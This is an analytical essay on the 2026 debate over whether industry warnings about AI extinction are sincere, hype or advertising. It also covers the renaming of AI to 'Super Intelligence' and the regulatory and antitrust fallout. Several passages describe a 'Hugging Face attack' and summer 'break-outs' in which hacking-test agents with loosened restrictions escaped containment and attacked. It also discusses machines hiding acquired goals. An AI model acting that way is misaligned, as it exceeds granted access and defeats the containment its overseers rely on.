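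The government's reasons were fairly plain. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which described an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 71 per cent of Americans wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would have opposed a new data centre in their community. The order's fact sheet, which 1news.az's *Белый дом* carries in Russian, said the new name would keep agencies focused on expanding the technology and its uses. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports that Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the renaming "just marketing".

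In October, Trump called people who kept using the old term, "AI", enemies of the White House. On 27 October he threatened to ban it in "all relevant documents, and everything else", but his order binds only the executive branch, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026).

Dale Carrico had expected the idea of superintelligence to guide officials who would never say the word. Trump instead applied the word to software that people already use. His administration announces on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is "in a race" for Super Intelligence, which by the order's definition it has had for decades. Nobody can win or lose such a race, so the slogan can justify any amount of spending. The new usage also confuses the debate about prohibition, because people who want to ban superintelligence do not mean today's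 software. Common Dreams had to explain to its readers that Wang was not using the word in the president's sense.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was criticizing journalists and academics who accept a company's boasts and then condemn the company for them. For example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted that it could sway voters with psychological profiles based on Facebook data. Its critics repeated the boast as an accusation, so readers could conclude that the firm and its critics agreed it had this ability. Britain's Information Commissioner finished investigating the firm in 2020 and found that its methods were mostly standard.

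The Marxist writer Richard Seymour applied the idea to Coxon and Hubinger a week after the resignation, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He did not doubt their sincerity, but argued that a technology able to end the human race must also be worth an enormous share of society's resources. In the race to build it, he wrote, "the risk is the justification," since conscientious companies can say that they have to build the machine before careless ones do.

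This stretches Vinsel's idea. Vinsel was criticising outsiders, who lend a company credibility because they have nothing to gain from it. Coxon and Hubinger were insiders, who may know more than outsiders but also have an interest in the company's importance. A warning from either group is hype only if it exaggerates. A doctor who warns that a drug can kill is not advertising the drug if the warning is true. So critics who make the charge of criti-hype still have to argue about whether the danger is real, and Seymour saw that he needed to do so.

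Nick Bostrom and his successors fear that a machine might acquire goals by accident and hide them. Seymour answers that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no existence between uses. Researchers may say that it "wants" something as a convenient way to predict its behavior, but he thinks they then start treating that description as a cause.

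He is right that the word invites the slip, but the danger depends on whether a system reliably steers toward some result when people put obstacles in its way. A chess program has no desires, yet it will take an opponent's queen and find ways around the opponent's defences. Engineers can test for this behaviour without settling whether the system has a mind. The point about existing only between uses is also weaker for agents, which keep notes and files and can work on one task for hours.

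The Hugging Face attack shows where Seymour and Bostrom differ. According to a summary in the Italian weekly Internazionale, Seymour argued that the models had not rebelled but had done what OpenAI prepared them to do when it connected them to tools, relaxed their safety restrictions and set them a hacking test. But Bostrom's paperclip machine does not rebel either; it only carries out its task. Seymour's account rightly blames OpenAI for the attack, but it does not make another one less likely.

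He also cited OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an example of hype, arguing that the company had built on two mathematicians' work and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as open. The institute has a long waiting period, so the listing is weak evidence about whether a proof is correct.

### Framing, timing and advertising

The science writer Philip Ball thought arguing about probabilities was a mistake. In Prospect he wrote that the real objection to Coxon and Hubinger concerns "the framing". Reporters had assumed that people who make a technology must know best what it will do, and had asked little about where their claims came from. The linguist Emily Bender told him that the news media treated insiders as experts whether they were enthusiastic or terrified, and relegated everyone else to a "sceptics box". Ball added that this works so well because the companies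 have inherited two centuries of stories about creatures that turn on their makers, from *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots, *R.U.R.*

Ball's complaint about expertise has some force. Coxon knew how quickly models were improving, but training them does not teach anyone how governments, armies or power companies would respond to a dangerous one. His estimate of the danger required both kinds of knowledge. This does not show that the fear is confined to the industry. In a survey of some 800 published AI researchers in 2023, about a third put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. Most of them did not work for the leading companies, though they may have absorbed the same stories.

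Ball also argued that AGI is an arbitrary idea, since its advocates count only abilities they can measure and sell, and leave out empathy. This is a fair reason to dislike the word "general", but it fails as an answer to Hubinger, because a machine that could plan and hack would be more frightening without empathy than with it.

Natasha Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives' beliefs or motives, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already does. She found the timing suspicious, because left and right were coming together to oppose data centres and schools had begun to ban AI from classrooms.

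But Coxon chose the moment, and he was attacking the executives, so the timing is weak evidence against them. Lennard's claim about convenience is a version of the distraction argument, for which experiments on individual readers have found little support. The autumn offers a further test, since opposition to data centres should have faded if the warnings had drawn attention away from them. Quinnipiac's figure of 73 per cent came more than two weeks after Coxon's posts, and in November Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres together with a ban on superintelligence. One poll cannot show a trend, but politicians evidently did not find that one cause displaced the other.

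Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made the mildest version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepted that the risks could be real, but thought a warning could be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intended it. He argued that AI companies need to sell something of unprecedented power because they are asking investors for unprecedented sums, and that a machine able to end civilisation could surely handle some work emails.

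He also noted that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the pause letter of March 2023. The money might have come anyway, since ChatGPT had already shown investors a product. His own research points to a limit on the argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial success. The companies' advertisements show people organising book clubs and writing fan letters. If fear sold chatbots to the public, one would expect the companies to use it in their advertisements.

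### A false belief that does harm

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had been complaining for some time about what he called "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* compares AI companies to an imaginary Ford that publishes a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and regrets that it can do nothing while less cautious car makers exist.

Newport's earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, compared Eliezer Yudkowsky to a conference speaker who discusses fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without explaining how anyone would clone one. Newport thought that after ChatGPT, writers who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began asking what would happen *when* it did. Alfred Nordmann had made the same complaint about ethicists of human enhancement nearly twenty years earlier.

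A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied under the essay that people should certainly be giving talks about fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the dinosaur, nearly all of them thought it possible, and the sceptics among them expected it in fifteen years rather than five. The researcher added that families and governments routinely plan twenty years ahead for things that may not happen.

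After Coxon's resignation, Newport took a different line. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build a superintelligence, and that believing they can makes them reckless. People who think that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. His example was the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave agents dangerous abilities, removed restrictions and ran them with poor containment, because it wanted a good score on a test it saw as a milestone. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway and hoping that one would finish the course without crashing.

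In his first claim, he dismissed the idea that models could help to build better models as a trope from the 1960s, but by November METR was attributing most of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI itself. Superintelligence may still be far off, but it is no longer fair to call this mechanism a "fairy tale".

The second claim holds up better, and Coxon's account supports it. He thought the danger was real and Newport thought it was imaginary, but both said that belief in it drives companies to race, because each expects someone worse to win otherwise. Both wanted outsiders to intervene. Newport would let the companies continue under ordinary safety rules if they concentrated on useful products, while Coxon thought they might have to stop improving their models for a time. A regulator unsure who is right about the danger could start with Newport's rules, which make sense in either case.

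### Does fear sell?

An older reply to the charge is that the warnings existed before there was anything to sell. I. J. Good wrote of possible extermination in 1959, and Bostrom's book appeared more than a year before OpenAI existed. Ball made the same observation and gave it as a reason to wonder why Coxon caused such a stir. The reply rebuts the idea that marketing departments invented the danger, but it does not answer Seymour or Serazio, because a company can still use an existing fear to sell a new product.

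Some of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run a non-profit institute that wants the work to stop. Hinton no longer works for Google, and Coxon gave up a career in one of the best-paid industries in the world. A former employee may still own shares, but someone hoping to raise their value would be unlikely to ask for a ban on improving the product.

Hubinger is harder to defend against the charge of salesmanship, because he still worked for Anthropic and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he warned that AI was dangerous and contradicted the claim a clever salesman would have added, that only his firm could be trusted with it.

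The economics writer Noah Smith answered the charge in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), six months before Coxon's resignation. He imagined a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly, leaves its owners unable ever to work again, and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of killing everybody, odds he took from statements by Altman and Amodei. No sane customer would buy it. Smith thought people might build such a thing anyway because they think somebody else will if they don't, and because they hope that if it doesn't kill them it will make them immortal.

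*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column written for The Straits Times that spring, suggested an answer. Studies since the 1940s have shown that speakers are more persuasive when they admit a weakness, especially if the audience is educated or sceptical. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, then released it without disaster and with a lot of free publicity. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few companies because the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software.

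The two cases differ in their evidence. OpenAI's warning was a guess that turned out wrong, while software makers could check the flaws that Mythos found, and the column itself called the evidence "unsettling". The research on persuasion also supports the charge less than it seems to. A 1999 review by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that admitting a weakness made a message more persuasive if the speaker went on to answer it, but not if the speaker left it unanswered. Anthropic's publicity for Mythos fits the first pattern because it came with a programme to repair the flaws, but Hubinger's post does not, because it admitted that there was no plan.

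"Fear sells" can be true of one audience and false of another. The American public mostly dislikes AI, and would have done so without Coxon. Investors are the audience that matters most to Seymour and Serazio, and the little evidence about them is mixed. Lennard acknowledged that AI shares had fallen in the days after the warnings, though share prices fall for many reasons. Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risks in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But lawyers make companies name anything in a prospectus that might lose investors money, because investors can sue over omissions. The entry is therefore poor evidence of salesmanship and only slightly better evidence that Anthropic believes the warning.

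### Who escaped regulation?

Seymour concluded that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation. This is a claim about consequences, and several from autumn 2026 can be examined.

| 2026 | What happened | What it means for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| June | Trump's order on advanced AI | Voluntary framework for the most capable models |
| September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist |
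| 18 September | Chatbot subscribers sue four companies | Possible penalties for agreeing to slow down |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promises of internal controls and regular meetings |
| October | Federal Trade Commission issues subpoenas and demands testimony | Compulsory answers about safety incidents |

The accord is the best evidence for Seymour. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it after the lunch on 29 September, as did Musk and the president of OpenAI. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls and meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write these steps into law. When a reporter asked whether the document was legally binding, Trump called it "morally binding". These details come from Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, a Vietnamese report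 that draws on Reuters and CNBC. Senator Mark Warner complained that the president had answered the companies' own warnings by renaming the technology and asking them to police themselves. The executives had warned of danger and ended up in charge of managing it, a sequence James O'Sullivan had described a year earlier.

But the companies had escaped binding federal rules before Coxon resigned, so the accord continued an existing policy. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refused to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary framework for developers, with the National Security Agency testing models against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

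Trump also rejected the warnings, telling reporters that he did not want to slow AI down. Lidovky.cz's *Místo AI říkejte superinteligence, přikázal Trump. Opravovat se musel i Musk* reports that he did not share experts' fear of losing control. Musk, standing beside him, apologised for saying "AI" instead of "SI", then described the technology as a path to an age of abundance. The promise of abundance therefore helped the companies more that day than the extinction warnings did.

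Politicians who believed the warnings asked for much harsher rules. Sanders announced his bill the day after Coxon's posts, and its penalties match those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona cited the warnings from inside the industry as the reason to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Congress has passed neither measure, but if the warnings were a sales pitch, they at least misfired, since they led members of Congress to propose prison for the sellers.

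The subpoenas came from an inquiry that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, began in the summer, before Coxon was publicly known. CBS News reported that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents and privacy. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack seem to have prompted the inquiry more than talk of extinction did. This fits Newport's view that regulators can act on what companies have done without having to judge what they might build.

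The lawsuit reversed the charge of salesmanship. The Associated Press reported that subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A joint slowdown could benefit the companies, which would spend less on the next model while still charging for the existing one. American courts don't accept safety as an excuse for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The subscribers still have to prove that the companies agreed, and similar public statements alone are not enough.

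Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance. Executives who say they can't slow down alone are therefore partly right, and the law makes it risky for them to slow down together. Only a government can remove that obstacle, so it matters what each speaker asked governments to do. Coxon asked for costly action that might include a ban, Amodei asked for permission for companies to discuss safety, and Wang made no request that anyone could refuse.

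### The same dismissal from the right

Some people who want less regulation hold views of the warnings close to Seymour's. The Dossier, a newsletter that has adopted the president's "SI", described the "doomers" as sincere and "entirely delusional". Much like Seymour, it blamed the summer's break-outs on engineers who had set up the test environments badly, and said software has no desire for freedom. It too raises the question of who benefits, arguing that elaborate safety rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors. In June its article *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* had called the warnings a copy of climate alarm and pointed out that the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Critics on the left also argue from resemblance against AI companies, but the newsletter's version is an argument against climate science as well.

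If the warnings are a device for avoiding regulation, as one camp holds, they should lead to fewer rules for the leading companies, and if they are a device for obtaining protective regulation, as the other holds, they should lead to more. So far Congress has not passed a licensing law that would shut out small rivals. The explanation in a column in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, fits the accord better than either camp's. The column argues that firms which promise extraordinary powers can present themselves as indispensable advisers on how to govern them. These firms don't need to write the rules if they can influence which risks get attention and whose expertise counts.

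The left is no more united. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "the risk isn't the software", blamed "technofascists" and said no superintelligence is coming. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* takes the companies at their word and asks why private firms are allowed to hold such power. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage with the subject and so left it to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called this a generational mistake. The criticism fits Prescod-Weinstein better than Sanders, who by the end of November was asking the incoming Democratic majority to ban superintelligence. By then a Republican president had put the word "superintelligence" on government letterhead.
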